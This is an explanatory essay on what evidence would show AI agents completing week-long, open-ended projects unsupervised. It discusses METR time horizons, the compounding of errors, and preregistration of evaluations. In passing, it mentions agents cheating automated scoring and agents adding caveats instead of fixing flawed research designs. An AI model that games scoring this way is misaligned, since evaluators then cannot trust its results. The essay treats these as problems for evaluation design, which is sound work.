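# What would count as a credible demonstration that AI agents can finish week-long projects unsupervised

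## The claim to be demonstrated and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a command line or files. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies and researchers have set agents to write a web browser, run a small shop and carry out research. The claim to be demonstrated is that an agent can complete, without human help, an open-ended project that would take a skilled person about a week. This claim matters a good deal to employers and to people who forecast AI progress.

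*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises them as showing continued gains where a machine can check the answer and weaker results where success depends on judgment.

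This section uses an invented project to define its terms. A firm with two shops sells bicycle parts and keeps its stock in a spreadsheet of 4,000 lines, many of them duplicates. The owner writes two pages describing a better system. Staff should scan parts in and out with a phone, each shop should see the other's stock, someone should get a warning when a part runs low, and the accountant wants a monthly export. A freelance developer reads the two pages and quotes 40 hours, but the owner gives the pages to an agent instead.

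The two pages are the brief. A scaffold is the software that gives the agent's model tools, memory and instructions and keeps it running. The scaffold affects the result, so METR picks and adjusts one for each model on a small practice set before it measures anything, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A run is one attempt at the project, from the brief to delivery or failure. If the agent gives up halfway, the attempt still counts as a run, and as a failure. Delivery is when the agent hands over the work as finished, which here means the program, the cleaned-up stock list and any instructions the staff need.

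### The four parts of the claim

A week of work means one connected piece of work that would take a skilled person about 40 working hours. METR (2026) counts a month as 167 working hours, which is roughly the same rate. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task on METR's definition, because a thousand people could take one each. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The stock system is also connected work, because how the developer merges the duplicates on Monday determines what the scanner can do on Thursday.

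A project is open-ended if its brief leaves real choices to the worker and supplies no complete automatic test of success. The two-shop project is open-ended because its owner has not said what should happen when both shops sell the last brake cable within the same minute, and no existing program can mark the finished system right or wrong. By contrast, when a Cloudflare engineer used an agent to rebuild the web framework Next.js in about a week, the target was well specified and came with test suites, as Kapoor and colleagues point out.

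An experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an agent can do well at every step a test can check and still fail the project. Agents were given the central questions of two unpublished research papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but both of the papers they produced were clear rejections. They had proposed sensible directions, then dismissed them based on small hand-made or synthetic datasets. When automated reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats and carried on.

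"Unsupervised" means that nobody intervenes between the brief and the delivery. An intervention is any human act during that time that changes what the agent does or can do, such as correcting a mistake, answering a design question or supplying a password. Some interventions deal only with an incidental obstacle, a barrier unrelated to the ability under test, such as a crashed server. Others happen at a checkpoint, a planned point at which a human reviews the work and may correct, redirect or approve it before the agent continues. Both are common in ordinary use. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's researchers use agents, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one intervention.

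The last part of the claim, "completed", means that the work is accepted, or judged good enough to be paid for or used as it stands. A program that starts up and looks right may still fall well short of that. At the software company Cursor, hundreds of agents wrote a browser of over a million lines in a week. It could display simple websites, but Kapoor and colleagues judge it far from production quality.

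These four parts make company announcements easier to interpret. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is a considerable achievement, but it differs from the claim discussed here because the tasks are well defined rather than open-ended and a human directs the work.

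### Hours of labour and hours of running

A week of work is an amount of human labour, which is separate from an agent's running time, the clock time it spends on a run. METR reports that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. An agent might therefore finish the stock system overnight, and it would still have finished a week-long project.

An agent can also run for a long time while doing little work. When Kapoor and colleagues had an agent publish an iPhone app, it built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, then spent ten days checking whether Apple had approved it. An agent may also run for a long time because it is stuck. Their survey includes a Claude model that played Pokémon Red on a livestream in 2025 and spent about 80 hours stuck in one place, though most children can finish the game in around 25 hours. A generous time limit doesn't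 ensure that an agent will use the time. Kirgis and colleagues allowed six days for questions that had occupied the human authors for months. Their agents rushed through the initial exploration in hours and stopped with time left and more than half of the main budget unspent.

The time a person would need for a task is easy to confuse with the time an agent takes to do it. OpenAI sorted its researchers' tasks by the estimated time a human would need. Fortune (2026) described the same tasks as ones that "took agents between four and eight hours", which misreports those estimates as the agents' running times. Some benchmarks don't give human times at all. *AgencyBench* (2026), a set of 138 tasks grouped into 32 scenarios, describes a scenario's length as about 90 uses of a tool, a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and hours of execution. A reader cannot tell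 from those figures whether a person would need an afternoon or a month.

Adding together the running time of several agents produces even larger numbers. OpenAI counts in "agent-workdays" of eight hours, and by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 for every human workday. By October the average was 5.7 a day per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But thirty agents running in parallel for eight hours log 240 hours, or six 40-hour weeks, even if they all repeat the same small job. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the running time yields 3.1 times the scientific output.

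### Three claims of different strength

"Agents can do week-long projects" can mean at least three things. The weakest, here called the possibility claim, is that an agent has done such a project at least once. The reliability claim is that an agent usually does projects of a stated kind, such as stock and booking systems for small firms. The replacement claim, the strongest of the three, is that someone who would otherwise hire a worker for such projects can use an agent instead.

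One run is enough to support the possibility claim, provided that outsiders can check what the agent did and what people did. Failures in other runs do not refute it. Kapoor and colleagues defend this kind of evidence, arguing that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance. Finding the limit of what agents can do calls for the best case, with enough money and patience to get past accidental failures. They also value such evidence as an early warning, since an ability that appears only under favourable conditions today may soon be widespread.

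The same single success is very weak evidence of reliability. To measure reliability, an evaluator needs many projects of the stated kind and a count of every run, including failures. Kirgis and colleagues explain how failures can go uncounted with AI-written research papers. The papers are cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest.

The closest public figures to a measure of reliability in everyday work cover much shorter tasks. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks worth two to four human hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks worth four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. "Projects of a stated kind" therefore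 has to mean a kind that stays the same over time.

Showing that agents can replace people requires comparing them with people hired for the same projects and held to the same standard. METR warns that a model's 50% success rate on tasks of a given length does not mean that such tasks can be handed over to it, because some work that is hard to check and where mistakes have serious consequences is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. For example, if half of the delivered systems are sound and the bicycle-parts owner cannot read code, the owner must pay somebody to find out whether this one is sound. Replacing people on such projects would still not amount to replacing them in their jobs, since most jobs, as METR notes, involve dealing with other people and standards of success that no algorithm can score.

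Much of the public argument is between people who have different claims in mind. Early in 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used a team of Claude agents to write a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can execute. Enthusiasts saw months of expert engineering compressed into days, while critics compared the result with what a competent compiler engineer would produce. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the dispute to ambiguity about what the experiment measured, which seems right. The enthusiasts had good evidence that agents can write a compiler, which is compatible with the critics' good evidence that agents can't replace a compiler engineer.

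In a similar, more recent dispute, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task length that models should manage based on their benchmark scores with the length OpenAI and Google record in their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the projected length is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that the charts are badly misleading about current abilities. They do mislead anyone who uses them to forecast performance in everyday office work, but they may still be accurate for self-contained tasks with clear success criteria. METR itself describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real paid work.

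### Benchmarks and open-world evaluations

That dispute reflects a difference between two ways of testing agents. A benchmark is a large set of tasks with automatic scoring. An open-world evaluation, a term proposed by Kapoor and colleagues, consists of one or a few long, real tasks, which people then examine closely. Kapoor and colleagues use five features to tell the two apart: whether the agent works among live users and services, whether the task would take a person days or weeks, how few tasks there are, whether humans may step in at incidental obstacles, and whether evaluators judge the agent mainly by reading logs of what it did. No single feature is decisive. OpenAI's GDPval, a set of long professional tasks, resembles an open-world evaluation when experts grade the work by hand, but an ordinary benchmark when a language model grades it.

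Benchmarks can overstate ability because developers can train models on any task specified precisely enough to score automatically. METR acknowledges that this problem affects its own work. Developers train models heavily on automatically gradable tasks, it says, so a benchmark has to be more realistic than the training material to avoid overstating ability. Test questions also leak into training data.

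But benchmarks can also understate ability. An agent that could do the work may fail because it meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, or because a website limits how often it can request data. The C compiler experiment cost about $20,000, which is too expensive to repeat for hundreds of tasks, so benchmarks use smaller budgets and simpler work.

An open-world evaluation avoids some of these distortions but has its own. It overstates ability if the people running it help more than they record, or if they publish only the run that worked. Kapoor and colleagues found that reports often come only from the experimenters, with little independent checking. An open-world evaluation can also understate ability when a single run goes badly for reasons that have little to do with the model. Kirgis and colleagues worried that their scaffold had caused the failures, so they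 repeated one of the two projects with a different model and scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures. They could not remove possible bias from the grading, because the graders had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers.

For week-long projects neither method is sufficient alone. A benchmark yields a success rate but depends on an automatic test, which an open-ended project by definition lacks. An open-world evaluation can use the right kind of project, but it usually comprises too few runs to support a rate, and its rules permit some human help. A credible demonstration has to borrow from both, and seven criteria cover what it needs:

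- Length: the project contains about a week of connected human work.
- Advance choice: someone selects the projects and fixes the rules before any run begins.
- No human help: nobody intervenes between brief and delivery.
- Acceptance: a client, or a competent judge in the client's place, would pay for the work or use it as it stands.
- Repeated success: the agent succeeds across many runs, with the failures counted.
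- Cost: the whole expense, including checking and failed runs, compares well with a human worker's.
- An honest route: the agent did the work itself, without copying a finished solution or exploiting a gap in the scoring.

The possibility claim requires a single run that meets the conditions of length, no human help, acceptance and an honest route. Choosing the project in advance would make such a run more convincing, but a success still counts if someone picked the project afterwards. The reliability claim also requires repeated success and projects chosen in advance, because a success rate means little if the evaluator selected the projects after seeing the results. The replacement claim requires all seven conditions.

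## Measuring whether a project is a week long

The developer who quoted 40 hours for the bicycle-parts system was guessing. Another developer might have quoted 25 hours or 70, so a demonstration that relies on one quote may involve only half a week of work. METR has the best-known method for replacing these guesses with measurements. It estimates an agent's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the agent is expected to succeed on at a stated rate, usually 50%. People who say that agents can now do a week of work are generally referring to METR's time horizons.

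### How METR calculates a time horizon

For the calculation, METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), Berkeley statisticians who reanalysed METR's data, say that people usually made about four attempts at each task.

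METR excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones, which is the nth root of the product of their n completion times. Suppose four developers build the stock system. Three finish, in 25, 40 and 64 hours, and the fourth gives up after 50 hours, which are not counted. The product of the three completion times is 64,000 and its cube root is 40, so the project counts as 40 hours long. An ordinary average would give 43 hours, because one slow developer raises it more.

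METR then has the agent attempt each of the same tasks in six independent runs, with limits on time and tokens, and a program scores every run. Staff then look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring and check that it had enough tokens to finish.

The last step turns these scores into a single number. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success down to near-certain failure:

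$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

Here t is the human time for a task, p is the agent's chance of success on it, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is one half. Because the logarithm is to base 2, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e to the power β. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 on the original tasks, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if β is below 0.25 for more than half of the models, because it considers human time too weak a guide to difficulty there.

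An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a β of 0.6 would have a 77% chance of finishing a 10-hour task, because 10 hours is two doublings shorter than 40 and the log-odds of success are therefore 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The same calculation gives 65% for a 20-hour task, 35% for an 80-hour task and 23% for a 160-hour task.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. At 80% success the odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by the curve's slope of 0.6 per doubling gives 2.3 doublings, and halving 40 hours 2.3 times gives about 8 hours. An agent with a 50% horizon of one working week therefore has an 80% horizon of about one working day. To succeed on four out of five week-long tasks, it would need a 50% horizon of about 198 hours, or five working weeks. A headline such as "AI can now do a week of work" omits the success rate, which can change the horizon by a factor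 of five.

### Running out of long tasks

Estimating the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time requires tasks both shorter and longer than that length. If the agent succeeds at nearly every task, its success rate starts to fall only on tasks longer than those tested, and many different curves fit the data about equally well. METR had this problem during 2026.

In January, METR released *Time Horizon 1.1*, which enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The added long tasks made the estimates more precise. On the old set, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of just under five hours, with a confidence interval that reached up to 21 hours. On the new set, its horizon was 5.3 hours, with an interval from 2.8 to 12. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks, down from six in the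 old set, and had estimated the other 26.

A few weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from less than a working day to more than a week and a half of work. Cotra (2026), despite working at METR, advised in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking the number literally, because there were few very long tasks, many of their human times were guesses, and the best models could already do nearly all the tasks in the set. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, suggested in April that the chart might soon be obsolete.

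In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours, or two working days, were unreliable with its tasks at the time. Until the autumn, METR's chart therefore could not have shown that an agent had a week-long horizon, even if one did.

The January release also showed how much the choice of tasks affects the result. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one version of the much older GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. METR attributes the shifts mainly to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs, with a small contribution from new testing software. The estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell, from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 days on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old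 ones because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Nguyen and Fithian define a horizon relative to a particular population of tasks. An agent therefore has no single horizon for every kind of work, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### The update of November 2026

METR published its next measurements on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research and development. The full title also includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

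The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The figure of about a work week for the best models applies to tasks that a machine can check. Faisal, again citing The Information, says the length of task that leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is in line with January's figures of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

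These findings are the best general evidence that agents can do some work of this length, but they are much less precise than "a work week" suggests. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates, as were most of those for long tasks in January. Neither press account gives a confidence interval. If the interval were proportionally as wide as the one for Opus 4.5 in January, a 40-hour horizon would have a range of about 21 to 91 hours.

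The doubling time also gives a rough estimate of how long agents would take to go from 50% success on week-long tasks to a more dependable 80%. Their 50% horizon would have to grow from 40 hours to 198 hours, which is 2.3 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take a little over eight months, if the trend continues and the slope of 0.6 from the original tasks still holds for much longer ones.

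Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. In one, METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

On the first of these tasks, Newsroom America writes that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", where models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal reports both findings and reasonably treats them as compatible, since a promising design may still not be one that METR would use. The models improved within a year, but a borderline rating from the people who would use the work is still well short of acceptance.

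The judgment tasks are too few to show how fast models are improving on them. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The update therefore supports a week-long horizon only for checkable tasks, and most real projects mix these with judgment tasks. An agent building the stock system could confirm by itself that a scan reduces the count by one. Deciding whether the low-stock warning should go to the shop manager or the owner requires judgment, and a horizon measured on checkable tasks provides little information about how well the agent would decide.

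### How errors in the human times affect the result

METR's original analysis treats the human time for each task as a known quantity. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the horizons on the more realistic assumption that these times are uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Random errors in the human times widen the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. But if the times are all wrong in the same direction, by about as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

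Leaving out failed human attempts is one source of such an error, because it makes a project look shorter than it is. The fourth developer in the example above had worked for 50 hours without finishing, so the job would have taken that person longer. ErnestScribbler finds that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%.

Noise in the recorded task lengths causes an error in the opposite direction, which METR (2026) examined in a March research note. Some four-hour tasks are labelled as eight hours and some eight-hour tasks as four, so success appears to depend less on length than it does, and the fitted curve is too flat. For a model that succeeds on most of the set, a flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%, which inflates the horizon. One way of correcting for this lowers the 50% horizons of the leading models by about 30%, although METR could not rule out any reduction from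 zero to 60%. The 80% horizons should perhaps go up by about 20%, because the flatter curve drops below 80% too early.

These two errors may not cancel out, because they have different causes and nobody has measured both on the new, longer tasks. The trend over time is more reliable than any single horizon, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the doubling time. However, METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks. That would make the long tasks look shorter than they should relative to the short ones, which could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

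Nguyen and Fithian question a different assumption, namely that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible rising curve that all the agents share:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here α is the agent's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. Using results from 26 models on METR's 228 tasks, they found that f is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. An advance from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Their version predicts held-out results better than METR's does. They do not dispute the exponential growth, since neither calculation uses release dates.

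This is mildly reassuring for week-long projects, because the flat stretch is at the short end of the scale. But finding it required many tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes. A set with 31 tasks of eight hours or more would probably not reveal a similar stretch between 20 and 60 hours, where a week's work would be hardly more difficult for an agent than half a week's. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time alongside the horizons, especially as benchmarks include longer tasks.

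The obvious remedy is to time more people, but this is expensive. Four attempts at one 40-hour project take 160 hours of skilled labour. Thirty such projects would take 4,800 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. A demonstration with only a few projects can afford this more easily than a benchmark can, and it should publish every recorded time, including those of people who gave up. Where even that costs too much, quotes from several independent freelancers are a reasonable substitute. Unlike a single quote, they would at least show how much the estimates differ.

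### Whose week it is

The people METR hires have never seen the task before, whereas most jobs draw on earlier conversations, familiar code and a good deal of unwritten knowledge. METR therefore recommends thinking of its two-hour tasks as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. Somebody who already knew the project would probably need less time.

At the bicycle-parts firm, a freelancer has to work out that "BRK-CBL" and "cable, brake" are the same part, and that one of the shops stopped using a supplier's codes in 2019. An employee who has kept the spreadsheet for ten years already knows this. If that employee could build the system in 15 hours, a project that takes the freelancer a week would take the employee two days.

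An agent with a one-week horizon on METR's scale may not be able to do what an established employee does in a week. Some of that work would take a newcomer a month, most of it spent learning, and an agent that starts from a two-page brief is also a newcomer.

Missing context may also account for part of the gap between METR's chart and the records of AI companies. Citing Naam's analysis, Faisal puts the horizon on real work, at an 80% success rate, at about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. Employees set those tasks in the middle of projects they knew well. Missing context is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the tasks were also messier and harder to score. Naam compares these horizons with one of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, also at 80%, but METR did not measure that figure. It is converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score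 that combines many benchmarks, and it is well above the 16 hours at which METR's tasks stop giving reliable results.

Evaluators should therefore state whose working time they used to judge that a project is a week long. A freelancer's time is the natural choice when the client would otherwise hire a freelancer, as the bicycle-parts owner would. To support a claim about replacing an employee, evaluators need to time someone who knows the firm. They could then fairly give the agent the documents and past correspondence that the employee would have.

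### One long task or many short ones

Two projects can both take 40 hours and differ greatly in how much their parts depend on one another. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose two measures to capture this in *Benchmarking the Residual*. Work exposure is the number of required steps that an evaluator can check separately. Dependency depth is the number of steps in the longest chain in which each builds on the last. Renaming a hundred unrelated items in a program has high work exposure and hardly any depth. Changing how a program stores its data may involve only four steps, but each depends on the one before: the new format, the storage code, the interface, and the part that users see.

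More steps mean more chances to fail, even if no step is harder than it would be alone. If an agent has an 80% chance of making each of four separate repairs, and its failures are independent, it will complete all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). A 41% success rate on the combined task therefore wouldn't show that the agent finds long work especially difficult.

If the agent completes all four only 10% of the time, something else is going wrong. Its earlier edits may have broken code that the later repairs rely on, or it may have lost track of the goal in a long record of its own actions. Peng and colleagues measure the shortfall with what they call the horizon residual:

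$$\Gamma = \ln\frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}$$

The expected rate is the product of the agent's success rates on the separate steps, each starting from a correct version of the work so far. The observed rate comes from runs in which the agent does the whole project. In the example, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, so the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as its results on the separate steps would predict. The residual does not identify the cause. To test whether the long record is responsible for the gap, for example, an evaluator would have to repeat the runs while clearing the record at intervals.

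Existing benchmarks suggest that the shortfall can be large. Peng and colleagues cite SWE-Milestone, a set of 98 stages in the development of seven real software projects. Agents score around 80% or more when they start each stage from a clean copy of the code, but the best score is 38% when they continue from their own earlier work. For one agent working on the software library scikit-learn, the score fell from 93% to 21%. Some of that decline is ordinary compounding of failures across stages, which the comparison doesn't account for because the separate scores were not multiplied together to predict the combined result.

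ChainSWE, another benchmark they cite, arranges 304 software faults in 100 chains. Agents fixed 59% of the faults when all previous ones had been repaired correctly and 37% when they inherited their own previous repairs. This is a cleaner comparison because ChainSWE scores each repair individually in both conditions. Nearly half of the later failures, 318 of 663, were on faults that the same systems could fix from a correct starting point.

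If a week-long project consists of 40 connected one-hour steps, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the project 13% of the time. At 98% per step, it will finish 45% of the time. Real agents may do worse because their mistakes accumulate, or better because they notice and fix them. Peng and colleagues therefore treat this calculation as a baseline for comparison, not a description of how agents behave.

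A company that shows its agent completing each of those 40 steps from a clean start has not shown that the agent can do the whole project. The agent would have to start from the brief and work with the results of its own earlier decisions until delivery.

### Long tasks that are not open-ended

The 134 tasks in the EdgeBench benchmark represent an average of 57.2 hours of human effort, or nearly a week and a half of work. But agents get constant feedback during these tasks. They can make a change, see whether the result has improved and try again, so they seldom have to judge for themselves whether the work is good. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues set to write research papers had no such feedback.

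Success on EdgeBench is therefore good evidence that an agent can sustain a long piece of work and use what it learns along the way. It is much weaker evidence about open-ended projects, however many hours the tasks take. Short, open-ended tasks are also common. Deciding which of the two shops should get the last brake cable might take the owner ten minutes, but no program could mark the answer. An evaluator therefore has to assess length and open-endedness separately, by timing people for the first and by examining what the brief leaves undecided and what feedback the agent receives for the second.

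## Choosing the projects and fixing the rules before the test

A project can be a full week long and properly open-ended and still reveal almost nothing about an agent's reliability, if the company that built the agent chose the project after seeing which runs worked. Suppose an agent succeeds at 5% of week-long projects. The company has it attempt 50, keeps quiet about the failures and publishes a video of a success. The chance of having at least one success to publish is

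$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

Here p is the agent's success rate and n is the number of attempts, which the formula treats as independent of one another. It gives these chances of at least one success:

| True success rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |

An agent with an 80% success rate would almost certainly succeed at least once in 50 attempts, but an agent with a 5% success rate would still have a 92% chance of doing so. A viewer who doesn't know about the other attempts can barely tell the two apart. If the company had announced a single run in advance, the better agent would have been 16 times as likely to succeed.

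Fifty attempts need not cost much. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, tests whether agents can rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt one of them, a bioinformatics toolkit called gotree, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks the job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Fifty runs at $251 each would cost about $12,550.

Asking the company to repeat its success doesn't solve the problem, because the agent may succeed every time at one project in twenty and never at the other nineteen. The company could then repeat that project for journalists as often as it liked, and only new projects would reveal the 5% success rate.

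This can happen without dishonesty. A team may rewrite its instructions after each failure, think of the earlier runs as tests of a faulty setup, and stop when one works. To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro (2026) tested language models for anchoring, a tendency to drift towards a number they have just seen, in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. Across 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to none to the reverse, and a researcher could have published any of them.

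### Preregistration

The standard remedy is preregistration, which here means publishing the projects, rules and pass mark before any run begins. Medicine adopted it first. The registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now has more than half a million entries. Psychologists followed after discovering that many of their findings did not replicate. In 2015 a large collaboration repeated a set of published studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, compared with only 36% of the repeats. Vaccaro reports that preregistered studies tend to find smaller effects and more often find none.

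Preregistration is beginning to reach AI research. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, includes a check on whether an evaluation's developers publicly registered its design, including the criteria for selecting tasks, before building it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) used preregistration themselves in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. They were concerned with researchers who adjust a language model's prompts and settings until it gives the result they want. In one of their two tasks, models had to identify AI-generated text in peer reviews from 2020, which should have contained none.

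On 25 March 2026 they registered 11 configurations of prompts and settings and a rule for deciding which future model would count. They then ran the experiment on the first eligible model to appear, Grok 4.20. Seven of the configurations had produced a false result on the previous model, but six of those seven did not produce one on Grok 4.20.

That order would be risky for a demonstration by an AI company. Thomas and colleagues were guarding against researchers adjusting their prompts to suit a model, which they cannot do before the model exists. An AI company trains the model itself, so if it sees the projects first, it can train the model on them. The company should therefore finalize its model before the evaluator reveals the projects. The evaluator can still register them by publishing the selection rules and a cryptographic hash of the sealed briefs, a short code that would no longer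 match the briefs if anyone changed a word.

### What the rules have to settle

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can build stock and booking systems for small firms. A registration might fix the following:

- Pool: all such systems that firms request on two named freelance websites in March, if three freelancers independently quote 30 to 50 hours.
- Draw: the national lottery numbers on 2 April select projects from the numbered list.
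- Agent: the exact versions of the model and scaffold, with the full text of the standing instructions.
- Budget: $3,000 of computing per run.
- Time limit: seven days of running time.
- Permitted help: staff may restart a crashed server or solve a CAPTCHA, and nothing else.
- Judge: the client who wrote the brief, with a named replacement.
- Pass mark: the client would pay the quoted price for the system as delivered.
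- Reporting: every run counts from the moment it starts, including those that crash or that the company stops.

The random draw matters because selection can bias the result for or against the agents. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose the 20 software tasks in *SWE-Marathon* partly for their difficulty, and estimate them at 40 to 400 hours of expert work. No agent they tested succeeded in more than 30% of its runs, but that figure doesn't show how agents would do on typical projects of that length. The opposite bias affected Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), in which a forecaster scored ten predictions about AI made in January. The forecaster acknowledges choosing the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also made them easier for AI.

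Changing the budget can change the result. On its public leaderboard, Epoch AI gives agents ten billion tokens and seven days per attempt. In the original paper, most programs had a one-billion-token limit and no time limit. Epoch AI warns against comparing the two sets of scores.

The reporting rule is the hardest to enforce, since a company could secretly run fifty copies of its agent and report only the best result. An outside evaluator should start the runs. Trial runs beforehand are reasonable. Kapoor and colleagues did two before their iPhone app experiment, and these exposed several faults in the setup. But the trials should use projects from outside the pool, and the registration should disclose the trials. Vaccaro recommends that researchers state how many prompt versions and which models they tried.

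### Holding sceptics to the same pass mark

A fixed pass mark prevents a company from lowering the standard after a failure. It also prevents critics from raising it after a success.

The best attempts at gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one for a niche command that changes date annotations. Epoch AI treats the program as solved, while noting that this is not strictly true. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark that asks agents to rebuild programs, would have counted it as a failure because it requires an agent to pass every test. By that standard, the nine models tested in May rebuilt none of 200 programs. If the pass mark had been 95% of the tests, the best model would have succeeded on 3% of the programs. Either standard is defensible, but someone who chooses between them after seeing the scores already knows which conclusion each will support.

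Similarly, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* judged this "false in the relevant sense", on the grounds that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. That may well be right, but Amodei had not specified a measure, so supporters and critics could each choose one afterwards.

Suppose an agent delivers a stock system that the client accepts, but a critic objects that other programmers would find the code hard to maintain. If the registered pass mark did not mention maintenance, the agent has still passed, though maintainability would be a good requirement to add to the next test. It would be better to invite critics to comment on the pass mark before the first run, when they don't yet know which requirements the agent will fail.

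### Bets and forecasting questions

People who bet on AI progress also have to define success in advance. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) offered a public bet in which one task was to "reliably" write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or through conversation with a non-expert. Simply joining existing libraries together would not count.

In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage reused this criterion as one of ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Marcus, a critic of current AI, will pay $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and Brundage, a policy researcher, will pay $20,000 if it cannot. They settled in advance that they will agree on a panel of judges and that each task should use modest resources, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. That is ten times the human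 effort in a week-long project, so an agent could succeed at this task without coming close to working unsupervised.

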